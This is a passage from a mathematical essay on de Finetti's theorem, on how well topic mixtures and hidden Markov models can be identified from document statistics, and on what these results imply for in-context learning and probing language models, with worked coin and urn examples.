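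The theorem also doesn't imply that any process drew a topic at random. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn with an unknown share of white balls. If someone thinks the order of the draws is uninformative, their beliefs about the draws are exchangeable. The theorem represents those beliefs as a random choice of the urn's contents, followed by draws with replacement. In reality the contents were fixed, and μ describes the person's uncertainty about them.

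### What short documents leave open

If the only tokens are heads and tails, each topic is a coin with probability θ of heads. A particular document with h heads and t tails has probability E[θʰ(1−θ)ᵗ], where E is the average over μ. Multiplying this out gives a combination of the moments E[θ], E[θ²] and so on, up to E[θʰ⁺ᵗ]. The probabilities of n-token documents therefore determine the first n moments of μ and nothing else about it.

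This example compares three mixtures of coins. The first has two equally weighted coins, with biases 0.3 and 0.7. The second has three coins, with biases 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and weights 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The third allows every bias between 0 and 1, and the bias follows a Beta(2.625, 2.625) distribution, which is symmetric with a peak at 0.5.

| Document | Two coins | Three coins | Every bias |
|---|---|---|---|
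| One head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two heads | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Three heads | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Four heads | 0.1241 | 0.1289 | 0.1261 |

All three mixing measures are symmetric about 0.5 and have variance 0.04, so their first three moments are the same. They therefore give the same probability to every document of up to three tokens, although one has two topics, another has three and the last has infinitely many.

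Four-token documents have slightly different probabilities under the two-coin and three-coin mixtures. Each of the sixteen possible documents is 0.0048 more probable under the three-coin mixture if it has an even number of heads, and 0.0048 less probable otherwise. Documents with an even number of heads make up 51.3% of the total under two coins and 55.1% under three, so we would need about 2,700 documents for the gap to reach four standard errors.

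### How many tokens identify the topics

Suppose two mixtures, each of at most m coins, agree on documents of 2m − 1 tokens. Together they contain at most 2m different biases. For each bias, we subtract its weight in one mixture from its weight in the other. These differences sum to zero because the weights in each mixture sum to one. Since the first 2m − 1 moments agree, the differences also sum to zero after we multiply each by its bias θ, by θ², and so on up to θ²ᵐ⁻¹. This gives 2m linear equations in at most 2m unknowns. The equations have a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible because the biases are distinct, so every difference is zero and the mixtures are the same.

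Two tokens are not enough. If we give a 0.1 coin a weight of 0.2 and a 0.6 coin a weight of 0.8, the probabilities of one head and two heads are 0.5 and 0.29, the same as for equally weighted coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7. The mixtures first differ at the third token, where the probability of three heads is 0.173 for the first mixture and 0.185 for the second.

To rule out mixtures of more than m coins, we need one more token, making 2m. For the coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7, consider

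E[(θ − 0.3)² (θ − 0.7)²]

This quantity is a combination of the first four moments, so four-token documents determine it. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every coin in the mixture has a bias of 0.3 or 0.7. For the three-coin mixture it equals 0.0048, which is the difference between the two mixtures' probabilities of four heads. The corresponding polynomial for m coins has degree 2m.

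The same thresholds hold for any vocabulary. A mixture of m topics is n-identifiable if no other mixture of at most m topics gives the same distribution over n-token documents. It is n-determined if no other finite mixture of any size does. Every mixture of m distinct topics is (2m − 1)-identifiable and 2m-determined, and neither number can be lowered without further assumptions. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, credit this general result to a 2019 paper by Vandermeulen and Scott.

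Most sets of topics need much shorter documents. If the topics are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others (with negative weights allowed), three tokens identify them and four exclude every other finite mixture. The result for three tokens follows from Kruskal's theorem. Three coins are never linearly independent. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher cover the cases in between. If every k of the m topics are linearly independent, the mixture is n-identifiable when

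2m − 1 ≤ (k − 1) · n

and, for even n, it is n-determined when 2m − 2 ≤ (k − 1)(n − 1). For ten topics, these conditions give:

| Every k topics are independent, for k = | Tokens to identify the mixture among those with at most ten topics | Tokens to exclude every other finite mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the topics are distinct) | 19 | 20 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |

If we draw topics at random over a vocabulary of d words, any d of them are linearly independent with probability one. Three-word documents are therefore usually enough when the vocabulary has at least as many words as there are topics. Researchers sometimes sort words into clusters to make estimation easier, but this can increase the required document length. With 100 topics and 20 clusters, the condition requires 11 tokens per document.

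These bounds hold for every mixture that meets the stated condition. Much shorter documents may be enough if we can ignore exceptional sets of topics. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) gives a generic condition under which five-token documents identify 512 random topics over a vocabulary of 32 tokens, with probability one. For the same number of topics and vocabulary size, Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher's bound is 33 tokens if we assume that any 32 topics are linearly independent, and 1,023 if we assume only that the topics are distinct.

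Two-token documents are enough to recover the topics if every topic has an anchor word, a word with positive probability under that topic and zero probability under every other. The distribution of two-token documents determines the set of all weighted sums of the topics, and any rival mixture with the same distribution must have its topics in this set. A rival topic can't give negative weight to an original topic, because that topic's anchor word would then have negative probability. It also can't combine two original topics, because their anchor words could then occur in the same document, which never happens under the original distribution. Every rival topic is therefore one of the original topics. Do, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dirichlet Moment Tensors*, call the anchor-word condition strong and arguably unrealistic.

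So far each topic has used the same token probabilities throughout the document, but in some applications the probabilities also depend on position. In population genetics, for example, the subpopulation plays the role of the topic, and gene frequencies vary across the genome. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali, 2018) calls a position strongly separable if each possible value has a different probability in every component of the mixture. It proves that K components are identifiable if at least 2K − 1 positions are strongly separable, and that some models with fewer are not. A position is weakly separable if at least one value has a different probability in every component. If the positions are only weakly separable, the requirement rises to 2K.

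For ten components and two possible values, 2K − 1 is 19, while the generic theorem of Allman and colleagues requires only nine positions. But Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that most positions in genetic data have the same frequencies in every subpopulation. This places the parameters in a set of measure zero that the generic theorem does not cover.

Even when the exact distribution identifies a mixture, estimating the mixture can take an enormous amount of data. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for k components that works with the minimum of 2k − 1 separated positions. The number of samples the algorithm needs is exponential in k, with a base that grows as the components become more alike. The paper also proves an exponential lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid needing exponentially many samples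 in general.

Do and colleagues show that the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of documents when the fitted model has the right number of topics and the documents are long enough. If the model has too many topics, their guarantee uses the fourth root instead, so halving the error can take sixteen times as many documents rather than four.

### One topic per document or one per token

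Many documents mix several topics. The usual model for this is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which each document has its own proportions of K topics. Each token's topic is drawn from those proportions. The proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter c controls how much they vary between documents. Nearly every document has a single topic when c is close to zero, and all documents have similar proportions when c is large.

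Do and colleagues prove that, for a known c, there is an exact correspondence between LDA and the model with one topic per document. If the two models have the same topics with the same average weights, either law can be calculated from the other. For two tokens, the formula is

P_LDA(x₁x₂) = [P_one(x₁x₂) + c · P_one(x₁) · P_one(x₂)] / (1 + c)

where P_one is the law with one topic per document. The two tokens share one draw of a topic with probability 1/(1 + c), and otherwise their topics are independent draws. For longer documents, the formula averages over all the ways of dividing the tokens into groups, with one topic drawn for each group. We can work backwards from P_LDA because only one term involves P_one for the whole document. All the others involve shorter pieces, whose probabilities we can calculate first.

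LDA therefore has the same document-length thresholds as the simpler model. Previous work had established the correspondence only for documents of up to three tokens. It had established identifiability only when the number of topics was known and the topics either were linearly independent or had anchor words.

The assumption that c is known is important. Consider LDA with two equally common coins, whose biases are 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. The overall probability of heads in a document then has mean 0.5 and variance δ²/(1 + c), and its distribution is symmetric. Every choice with δ² = 0.04(1 + c) therefore gives the same three-token law as the mixtures in the earlier table:

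| Concentration c | Biases of the two coins | Probability of four heads |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.1241 |
| 3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1257 |
| 5.25 | 0 and 1 | 0.1261 |

For any fixed c, three-token documents identify the two coins. If c is unknown, the coins could range from a moderately biased pair to a pair in which each coin always lands the same way. The last row is the Beta mixture, which we can describe either as infinitely many topics with one topic for each document or as two topics with one topic chosen for each token.

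LDA also has a document latent in de Finetti's sense: the document's overall token distribution, a blend of the topics. LDA's mixing measure is spread over all possible blends, whereas the simpler model's is concentrated on K points. If documents can be of any length, the law determines the mixing measure and so distinguishes the two models.

### Describing the same law with topics or with themes

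Even with documents of unlimited length, the same law can have different descriptions. Suppose μ gives equal weight to four coins with biases 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. By de Finetti's theorem, the law determines these biases and weights. But if each document has one of two themes and each theme covers two of the coins, the law doesn't determine which coins share a theme. We could group the coins by the direction of their bias, with 0.2 and 0.3 in one theme and 0.7 and 0.8 in the other, or by its strength, with 0.2 and 0.8 in a "strong" theme and 0.3 and 0.7 in a "mild" one.

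After three heads, someone who groups the coins by direction is 96% sure of the theme that favours heads, while someone who groups them by strength is only 58% sure of the strong theme. Both then average over the coins within their themes and predict another head with probability 0.741.

There are seven ways to divide four topics into two themes, or infinitely many if a topic can belong partly to each theme. For instance, 60% of the documents with the 0.3 coin could come from one theme and 40% from the other.

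This doesn't contradict de Finetti's theorem, because tokens are not independent given the theme. In the theme with the 0.2 and 0.3 coins, the probability of heads is 0.25 at the start and 0.26 after one head. If we require tokens to be independent given the latent, and merge latent values with the same token distribution, the only possible latent is the four topics.

In everyday use, however, topics often resemble themes such as "sport", which covers documents about football and documents about tennis even though they use different words. If we define a theme as a particular set of token distributions, the law determines how common that theme is. But we can't use the law to choose the sets, so we can't use it to determine whether a collection of documents has two themes or four.

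### In-context learning as inference about the document

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. In 2021 Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma proposed that it is implicit Bayesian inference about a document latent. If θ is the task or concept behind a document, then

P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(θ | prompt) · P(next token | prompt, θ)

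where the sum is over the possible values of θ. Each example in the prompt raises the probability of the tasks that make it likely, so predictions come to depend mainly on those tasks. In Xie and colleagues' analysis, a hidden Markov model generates the tokens. According to Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, they showed that a language model can recover the rules for moving between hidden states as the number of examples goes to infinity. Wies and colleagues and Jiang later derived bounds on how many examples are enough.

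Jiao and colleagues object that all three analyses assume the trained model matches the distribution of its training text almost perfectly, which is hard to verify. They also criticise Jiang's result for implying that examples always reduce ambiguity about the task, which they often don't in practice. They attribute this problem to the result ignoring that some tasks are much more common than others. For example, if 95% of documents have the 0.3 coin and 5% have the 0.7 coin, a single head raises the probability of the 0.7 coin from 5% to 11%. The reader is then less certain which coin the document has, even though a head is typical of the 0.7 coin.

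Jiao and colleagues let θ influence each token in a way that also depends on all the previous tokens. By itself, this set-up allows θ to be the whole document, in which case the equation above holds for every predictor and can't explain why some learn from examples and others don't. An explanation has to restrict θ, for example by limiting the number of tasks or requiring that examples be independent given the task.

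Cagnetta and Christensen study a case with strong restrictions. They generate documents from D equally common topics, each a random distribution over K tokens, and draw the tokens independently given the topic. Two predictors then make sense, and both perform Bayesian inference about the document's topic. The specialised predictor knows the D topics and updates a belief about which one the document has. The in-context predictor treats the topic as new, with every token distribution equally likely in advance. After t tokens, it gives token *a* the probability

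(number of *a*'s so far + 1) / (t + K)

In de Finetti's terms, the specialised predictor's mixing measure is concentrated on D points, while the in-context predictor's is spread evenly over all distributions. Suppose the training topics are two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.3 and 0.7. After ten heads in a row, the specialised predictor gives another head a probability of 0.70, and the in-context predictor gives it 11/12, or about 0.92.

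The specialised predictor needs a number of tokens proportional to log D to identify a document's topic. The in-context predictor learns more slowly because it must estimate a whole distribution. Its excess loss after t tokens is about (K − 1)/(2t) when t is large.

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on such documents, with a vocabulary of 64 tokens and documents of length 128. When trained on 32 topics, the network matched the specialised predictor on documents from those topics. On documents from new topics, it did worse than giving every token the same probability. When trained on 8,192 topics, it matched the in-context predictor on both kinds of document.

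The amount of training data also matters. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32, the loss on new topics at first fell along with the loss on the training topics. With more documents, the network specialised, and its loss on new topics rose again. Cagnetta and Christensen predicted when specialisation would begin, without fitting any parameters. It requires more training tokens than the topics have parameters (D · K). The in-context rule appears after an amount of data that doesn't depend on D, so it comes first if D is large enough. They conclude that a network will always stop using the in-context rule as the data grows, unless something limits its size or training.

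In both phases, the network approximates Bayesian inference about a document latent, but it treats unfamiliar documents in opposite ways. We can therefore predict little about a network's behaviour from the fact that it infers a document latent unless we also specify the mixing measure. We can investigate the mixing measure from outside the network because both predictors give every string a positive probability, so their predictive distributions are also defined for documents from new topics. However, these experiments don't test the hidden Markov structure in Xie and colleagues' account, because token order carries no information.

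### Looking for topics inside networks

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for topics in the internal activations of language models. They argued that a network that predicts exchangeable text well is implicitly inferring the topic, so its activations should contain the document's topic proportions. De Finetti's theorem supports only the first claim, which is about behaviour, and they tested the second as a hypothesis. Their probe was a linear function followed by a step that turns its outputs into proportions. Its input was usually the network's final layer, either at a single token or averaged over the document, whichever worked better.

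Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words each, generated by an LDA model with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, so the true topic proportions were known. Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token in these documents, and a small version of BERT to predict missing words from the words on both sides. They compared the probes with LDA fitted to the same documents and with a word-embedding model, which learns a vector for each word directly from the true topic proportions. The table shows how often each method correctly identified a document's largest topic. At higher α, documents mix their topics more evenly, which makes the task harder.

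| Method | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the transformer | 82.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Probe on BERT | 83.6% | 51.5% | 46.6% |
| LDA | 87.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| Word embeddings trained on topics | 85.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% |

The word-embedding model did better than the probe on the transformer at every setting, although it doesn't predict text. Zhang and colleagues recognised that a network might only give each word its own vector, with the topics inferred by the probe. To test this, they created five sets of documents from five different topic models, trained a network on each, and fitted probes for every combination of network and documents. If the networks only recorded which words had occurred, a probe should have worked equally well on all five sets. The transformers' probes worked well only on documents from the topic model used in training, and the pattern was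 weaker for BERT. The transformers had therefore adapted to their training topics, but they may have done so only by giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar ways in those topics.

The mathematics also gave reason to expect some success. Under LDA, the correct probability of the next token is a weighted average of the topics' probabilities for that token, where each topic's weight is its expected proportion given the document so far. Five random topics over 1,000 words are almost certainly linearly independent, so we can solve for these weights. A perfect predictor's outputs therefore contain the expected proportions, and so do the final-layer activations used to compute those outputs, however the predictor arrived at the activations. This doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can extract the proportions from the activations, but the experiment provides evidence that it largely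 can.

Zhang and colleagues then probed GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT models that had been trained on ordinary text. They used posts from 20Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 online messages, and Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. These documents have no known true topics, so the probes had to reproduce the topic proportions from an LDA model fitted to the same collection, with 20 or 100 topics. As a control, they also probed a GPT-2 network with random parameters.

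| Network | 20Newsgroups, 20 topics | 20Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText-103, 20 topics | WikiText-103, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | 62.9% | 43.2% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |
| Random guess | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

A probe on the untrained network correctly identified each Wikipedia article's largest topic, out of 20, 58% of the time, so the words alone make much of the information easy to extract. Training raised this accuracy by about 30 percentage points. On 20Newsgroups, accuracy was also higher at positions where the network predicted words better, even after Zhang and colleagues controlled for position and the document's overall predictability.

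Real text is not exchangeable, since word order matters for grammar and meaning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that topics depend so little on order that the theorem still holds approximately for them. Even if it does, their results don't show which topics a network uses. The researchers chose to test 20-topic and 100-topic descriptions, and probes on the same networks recovered both well above the untrained baseline. A network that represented the document's word distribution in some other way could also pass both tests. Zhang and colleagues say that their LDA topics are unlikely to match whatever topics the networks have learned, and they propose looking for a method that doesn't depend on choosing a topic model beforehand.

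## A fixed document variable or a changing hidden state

One might expect a document's text to show whether the hidden variable behind it is fixed or changes along the way. But consider a predictor of coin tosses that follows the rule

P(next toss is heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

The probability of heads is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. These probabilities are the two-symbol case of the in-context rule that Cagnetta and Christensen's transformers learned. We can derive them either from a hidden variable that never changes or from one that changes after every toss.

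### One rule from a coin and from an urn

Suppose that someone draws a coin's bias θ once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then tosses the coin repeatedly. A particular sequence of h heads and t tails then has probability

∫₀¹ θʰ(1−θ)ᵗ dθ = h! · t! / (h + t + 1)!

To find the probability that the next toss is heads, we divide the value for h + 1 heads by the value for h heads. The result is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), which is the rule.

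Pólya's urn starts with two balls, one marked heads and the other tails. At each step someone draws a ball at random, records its mark, and returns it with a new ball of the same mark. After h heads and t tails, h + 1 of the urn's h + t + 2 balls are marked heads, so the next draw is heads with probability (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), as with the coin. Since these probabilities agree after every history, the urn and the coin give every finite sequence the same probability. Heads-heads-tails, for example, has probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/12 under the urn and 2! · 1!/4! = 1/12 under the coin.

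Fortini and Petrone note that Pólya's urn began as a model of contagion. Infections may cluster in a household because each one causes others, as in the urn, or because some households are more susceptible from the start, as with the coin. The difference matters to a doctor because preventing one infection would make later ones less likely only in the first case. The predictive law doesn't determine what happens when someone overrides a draw, so records of infections can't show which explanation is right, even if they fit the rule perfectly.

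In Bayesian statistics, the urn also describes how an observer learns the coin's bias. After h heads and t tails, the observer's belief about the bias is a Beta(h + 1, t + 1) distribution, and the urn holds h + 1 heads balls and t + 1 tails balls. Two histories give the same probabilities for the future exactly when they have the same counts, so the urn is the epsilon-machine of the coin's law.

We can convert any fixed latent into a changing one by taking the belief about the latent as the hidden state. We can also convert a changing state into a fixed one by drawing the entire path of a hidden Markov model's states before the first token and treating that path as a document latent. We can therefore determine whether a hidden variable is fixed only within a restricted class of models, such as those in which the tokens are independent and identically distributed given the latent.

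### Hidden Markov models whose state never moves

With finitely many topics, a topic model already is a hidden Markov model. Prosdocimi and Finesso (2018), in *Countable Partially Exchangeable Mixtures*, point out that one can take the topic as the hidden state, the topics' weights as the starting probabilities and the identity matrix as the transition matrix. For two equally common coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7, this gives

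ν = (½, ½),  T(heads) = [0.3  0; 0  0.7]  and  T(tails) = [0.7  0; 0  0.3]

Both matrices are diagonal, so the state never changes. The probability of heads-heads-tails is ½ · 0.063 + ½ · 0.147 = 0.105, the same as for the mixture.

No two-state model with a changing state generates this law. By the theorem of Vanluyten and colleagues, any equivalent two-state model has the matrices S · T(x) · S⁻¹ for some invertible S. The original matrices add up to the identity matrix, so the new ones do too, because S · S⁻¹ is the identity. At each off-diagonal position, the entries of the new matrices therefore add up to zero. Since none can be negative, all are zero, so the state never changes. The same argument works for m distinct topics and m states. The 0.7 chain had a square of two-state models, but here the law fixes the model up to the names of the states.

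A larger model may have a hidden state that changes. For example, we could split each coin into two identical copies and alternate between them. A theorem that Dharmadhikari proved in 1964 limits which exchangeable sequences such a model can produce. In Prosdocimi and Finesso's formulation, an exchangeable sequence of discrete symbols is a mixture of at most countably many topics if and only if it has a hidden Markov model whose chain is recurrent, meaning it is certain to return to any state it has visited.

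The states of a recurrent chain fall into classes that the chain never leaves. Within a class, the chain keeps returning to the same states, so the long-run proportion of each token is the same on every run in that class. Those proportions are the latent in de Finetti's theorem, so the latent has only one value for each class. The hidden state may change within the class, but the tokens are independent given the class.

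Dharmadhikari's theorem does not apply to Pólya's urn, because it assumes a stationary chain and the urn's contents are not stationary, although the sequence of tosses is. The urn can therefore have countably many states, one for each pair of counts, even though the bias of the corresponding coin can take any of the uncountably many values between 0 and 1. Prosdocimi and Finesso found that Dharmadhikari's proof needs only the absence of transient states, which are states that the chain may leave for good, so no recurrent chain with countably many states generates the rule. The urn's states are all transient, because it gains a ball at every draw and can never return to its earlier contents.

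They add that, for a finite set of symbols, the hidden chain is finite if and only if the mixture is. Transient states don't change this, because a finite chain eventually leaves them, and an exchangeable sequence has the same law if we discard its beginning. So no finite hidden Markov model follows the rule at every length. A finite mixture is enough for documents of limited length. By a standard result on numerical integration, a mixture of 500 well-chosen coins matches the rule for up to 999 tosses.

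### Mixtures of Markov chains

In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) studied a weaker symmetry than exchangeability, for sequences in which order matters. Under this symmetry, two strings have the same probability if they start with the same symbol and contain the same number of transitions of each kind. Diaconis and Freedman called this partial exchangeability, and others call it Markov exchangeability. For example, the strings *aabba* and *abbaa* both start with *a* and contain each of the transitions *aa*, *ab*, *bb* and *ba* once. The string *ababa* has the same letters, but it contains *ab* twice and *ba* twice, so its probability may be different.

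Their theorem concerns recurrent processes, here meaning those certain to return to their first symbol infinitely often. Such a process is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is Markov exchangeable. The document latent is then a table of transition probabilities, which one could estimate by counting transitions in a long document. Fortini and Petrone state that the law of the process determines the probability distribution over these tables.

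There is an urn version of this too, with one urn for each symbol. For two symbols, each urn starts with one *a* ball and one *b* ball. After an *a*, we draw from the urn for *a*, return the ball with another like it, write down its letter, and go to that letter's urn for the next draw. The probability that symbol y follows symbol x is then

(transitions from x to y so far + 1) / (transitions out of x so far + 2)

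If the first symbol is *a*, then *aabba* and *abbaa* each have probability 1/36, while *ababa* has probability 1/9. Drawing the transition table once at the start of the document, with independent and uniformly distributed rows, gives the same distribution over sequences. A writer with fixed habits and a writer who forms habits by repetition could therefore produce text with identical statistics.

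Prosdocimi and Finesso extended Dharmadhikari's theorem to this setting. They showed that a Markov-exchangeable process with a known first symbol is a mixture of at most countably many Markov chains if and only if it has a hidden Markov model with a recurrent chain. In their construction, the hidden state records both the transition table and the current symbol, and only the symbol changes. For example, five tables and ten symbols give 50 states, in five blocks of ten with no transitions between blocks.

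De Finetti had suggested another way to think of mixtures of Markov chains, which was to list the symbols that follow each *a* and those that follow each *b*, and allow each list to be reordered separately. Di Cecco (2009), in *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences*, notes that this condition is equivalent to Diaconis and Freedman's for recurrent processes but not for finite sequences. The string *aabba* is an example of the difficulty with finite sequences. The successors of *a* are *a* and then *b*, and swapping them gives *abbaa*. The successors of *b* are *b* and then *a*, but swapping these instead gives *aaba* with one *b* unused, because *a* has no successors left.

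### Processes that do not return

*Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (Halberstam and Hutchcroft, 2024) gives an example that shows why the theorem requires recurrence. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ... is Markov exchangeable, because no other ordering starts with 0 and contains the same transitions. But no mixture of Markov chains produces it, because a Markov chain that is certain to follow the first 0 with another 0 must do the same after every 0, and so never reaches 1.

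The same thing can happen with a finite vocabulary. Suppose every document opens with exactly two *a*'s and then contains only *b*'s. A predictor has to track whether one *a* or two have appeared, and no fixed table of transition probabilities provides that information.

Diaconis and Freedman conjectured that when a Markov-exchangeable process is transient, meaning that it visits each symbol only finitely often, the latent is a table of transition counts instead of a table of probabilities. Halberstam and Hutchcroft proved this 44 years later. They showed that if we fix the first symbol and the total number of transitions of each kind, at most one Markov-exchangeable process makes exactly those transitions. Given the table, the process follows a random route that makes each transition the listed number of times. Once we know the route after some point, all the possible orders of the earlier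 transitions are equally likely.

Their paper also covers processes in which some symbols recur and others don't. Every Markov-exchangeable process is a mixture, in exactly one way, of three kinds of process:

- recurrent Markov chains
- transient routes that use up a table of transitions
- finite routes of this kind followed by a recurrent Markov chain on other symbols

Transient routes require infinitely many symbols, so a finite vocabulary allows only the first and third kinds. The documents that open with two *a*'s are of the third kind. Their latent could also be described as changing, since we can think of the table as a stock of transitions that the document uses up.

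### What reordering can rule out

Some tests can reject particular kinds of fixed hidden variable, although none can show that a hidden variable is fixed. A topic mixture must be exchangeable, so finding two orderings of the same symbols with different probabilities is enough to reject it. In the 0.7 chain, 001 has probability 0.105 and 010 has probability 0.045, so no topic mixture generates it.

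This does not mean that something hidden is changing, because the 0.7 chain is a single Markov chain with a fixed table, and it passes the test for Markov exchangeability. The two-state model that keeps its state with probability 0.8 and emits 0 with probability 0.9 or 0.1 fails that test as well. The strings 00010 and 00100 have the same first symbol and the same transition counts, so any mixture of Markov chains gives them equal probability, but the two-state model gives them probabilities of 0.0272 and 0.0251.

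One could reply that each symbol depends on the last two symbols, or the last ten, according to a fixed table. Prosdocimi and Finesso say that their characterization still holds when each symbol depends on the last k. The corresponding test compares strings that have the same first k symbols and contain each block of k + 1 symbols the same number of times. Fewer strings meet these conditions as k increases. When k + 1 reaches the length of the document, the only block is the document itself, so there is no other string to compare it with and every law passes the test. The fixed latent is then as uninformative as one that consists of the whole document.

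Forecasts at different distances provide another test. If the tokens are independent and identically distributed given a fixed latent, then after any history the forecast is the same for every future token. In the two-state model above, after a single 0, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.692, the one after that with probability 0.615, and the tenth with probability 0.502. Fortini and Petrone cite Kallenberg's result that a stationary process is exchangeable if the forecasts for the next two tokens agree after every history. For processes that aren't stationary, agreement implies only that the sequence becomes approximately exchangeable in the long run, so any evidence of change may lie near the beginning.

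The source that emits only *ab* and *ba* passes every reordering test, although it is not a topic mixture. Leonetti (2016) discusses the reason in *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws Are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws*. Any exchangeable law for documents of a fixed length is a mixture of topics if we allow negative weights. This source is the mixture with weight 2 on the fair coin and −½ on each of the topics "all-*a*" and "all-*b*". Then *ab* has probability 2 · ¼ = ½, and *aa* has probability 2 · ¼ − ½ = 0.

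If all the weights are nonnegative, seeing a symbol can never make that symbol less likely to come next. Leonetti derives this necessary condition, which probabilists call reinforcement. The source of *ab* and *ba* violates it, because an *a* rules out a second *a*. For documents that use only two symbols, he also gives an exact test. It uses two matrices built from the document probabilities, and the law is a topic mixture if and only if neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Laws can often fail this test. He cites Wood's calculation that, for a randomly chosen exchangeable law on two symbols, the probability of extending to an infinite exchangeable sequence falls to zero as the documents get longer.

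The distribution of a short opening passage of a long exchangeable document is nevertheless close to a topic mixture. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* shows that, with c symbols, the distribution of the first k tokens out of n lies within 2ck/n of some mixture. For the first 10 tokens of a 1,000-token document with two symbols, the bound is 0.04, so some mixture gives every event involving those tokens a probability within four percentage points of the true one. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, proves a similar result for mixtures of Markov chains.

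### Changes too slow to detect

Even when a fixed latent and a changing one lead to different laws, the difference may be too small to find. Suppose that a source starts with one of the two coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7, chosen with equal probability, and that between one token and the next it switches coins with probability 0.00001. A 1,000-token document has 999 opportunities for a switch, so the probability that it contains none is

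0.99999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.990

Documents without a switch have the same distribution as documents from a source that never switches. The probability of any event can therefore differ by at most about one percentage point between the two sources. Any test that wrongly rejects the fixed coin in 5% of documents will detect the switching source in at most about 6%. This limit would be the same even if the coins had biases of 0 and 1.

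Collecting more documents helps, but slowly. A test can tell the sources apart only if at least one document contains a switch. With documents of 1,000 tokens, the test needs more than 230 of them for its detection rate to exceed its false-alarm rate by 90 percentage points. Longer documents are more likely to contain a switch. At 100,000 tokens, 63% of documents contain at least one, and at a million tokens almost all do.

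The one-point limit is an average over documents, weighted by how often they occur, so the two laws can disagree completely about what follows a rare history. Suppose a document's first 500 tosses include 350 heads in a typical order, and the next 20 tosses are all tails. A predictor based on a fixed coin uses only the totals. There are still 180 more heads than tails, so the coin with bias 0.7 remains almost certain and the probability of heads is 0.70. The run of tails would have to reach 200 to make the two coins equally likely.

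A predictor that allows switching starts with a probability of one in 100,000 per token that the coin switches. But each tail is 7/3 times as likely under the other coin, so a run of 20 tails is about 23 million times as likely. This far outweighs the low initial probability of a switch, so the predictor gives heads a probability of about 0.30. Such a history may never appear in a collection of documents, but someone who can query the predictor can write it out and compare the two predictions.

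## What behaviour alone supports about a network

Many hidden structures are compatible with the same conditional distributions, but those distributions still limit what can be happening inside a network that produces them. How strict the limits are depends partly on how the network stores information about earlier parts of the sequence.

### What an exact predictor has to remember

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single internal state. It can't go back to earlier tokens, so the argument about causal states applies to it. If the probability of even one continuation differs between two histories, an exact recurrent predictor must be in different states after them, because the same state would give the same predictions.

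A network's behaviour can imply that it has a lot of memory. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) describes cumulative Connect-4, a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. Each column holds n disks, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. There are (n + 1)⁷ possible combinations of column heights, and any two of them allow different sequences of future moves, because some column fills up sooner in one than in the other. With n = 1,000, a recurrent network that allows exactly the legal moves needs about 10²¹ internal states, or 70 bits of memory.

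The argument also works for predictors with small errors. If every predicted probability is within ε of the correct one, two histories whose correct next-token probabilities differ by more than 2ε must lead to different states. In Mess3, the correct probability of token 0 is 0.674 after 0 and 0.756 after 00, so a recurrent network with errors below 0.04 must distinguish these histories. It need not distinguish 00 from 000, after which the correct probabilities of token 0 are 0.756 and 0.765.

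However, the states need not differ in an easily readable way. A network could meet the requirement while storing the Connect-4 board in a scrambled code from which no linear function could recover the column heights.

### Why the argument is weaker for transformers

Most large language models are transformers, which keep activations for every token in the text so far and can use them at each new step. These activations amount to a complete record of the history, so a transformer meets the requirement trivially, whether or not it has inferred anything about the source.

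Suppose that every document starts with *a* or *b*, continues with fifty *c*'s, and ends by repeating its first letter. To predict the last letter, a recurrent network must carry the first letter through all fifty *c*'s, while a transformer can retrieve it at the fiftieth *c*. The transformer's activations at the thirtieth *c* could therefore be the same in both kinds of document. They have to differ only at the fiftieth *c*, where the correct next token depends on the first letter.

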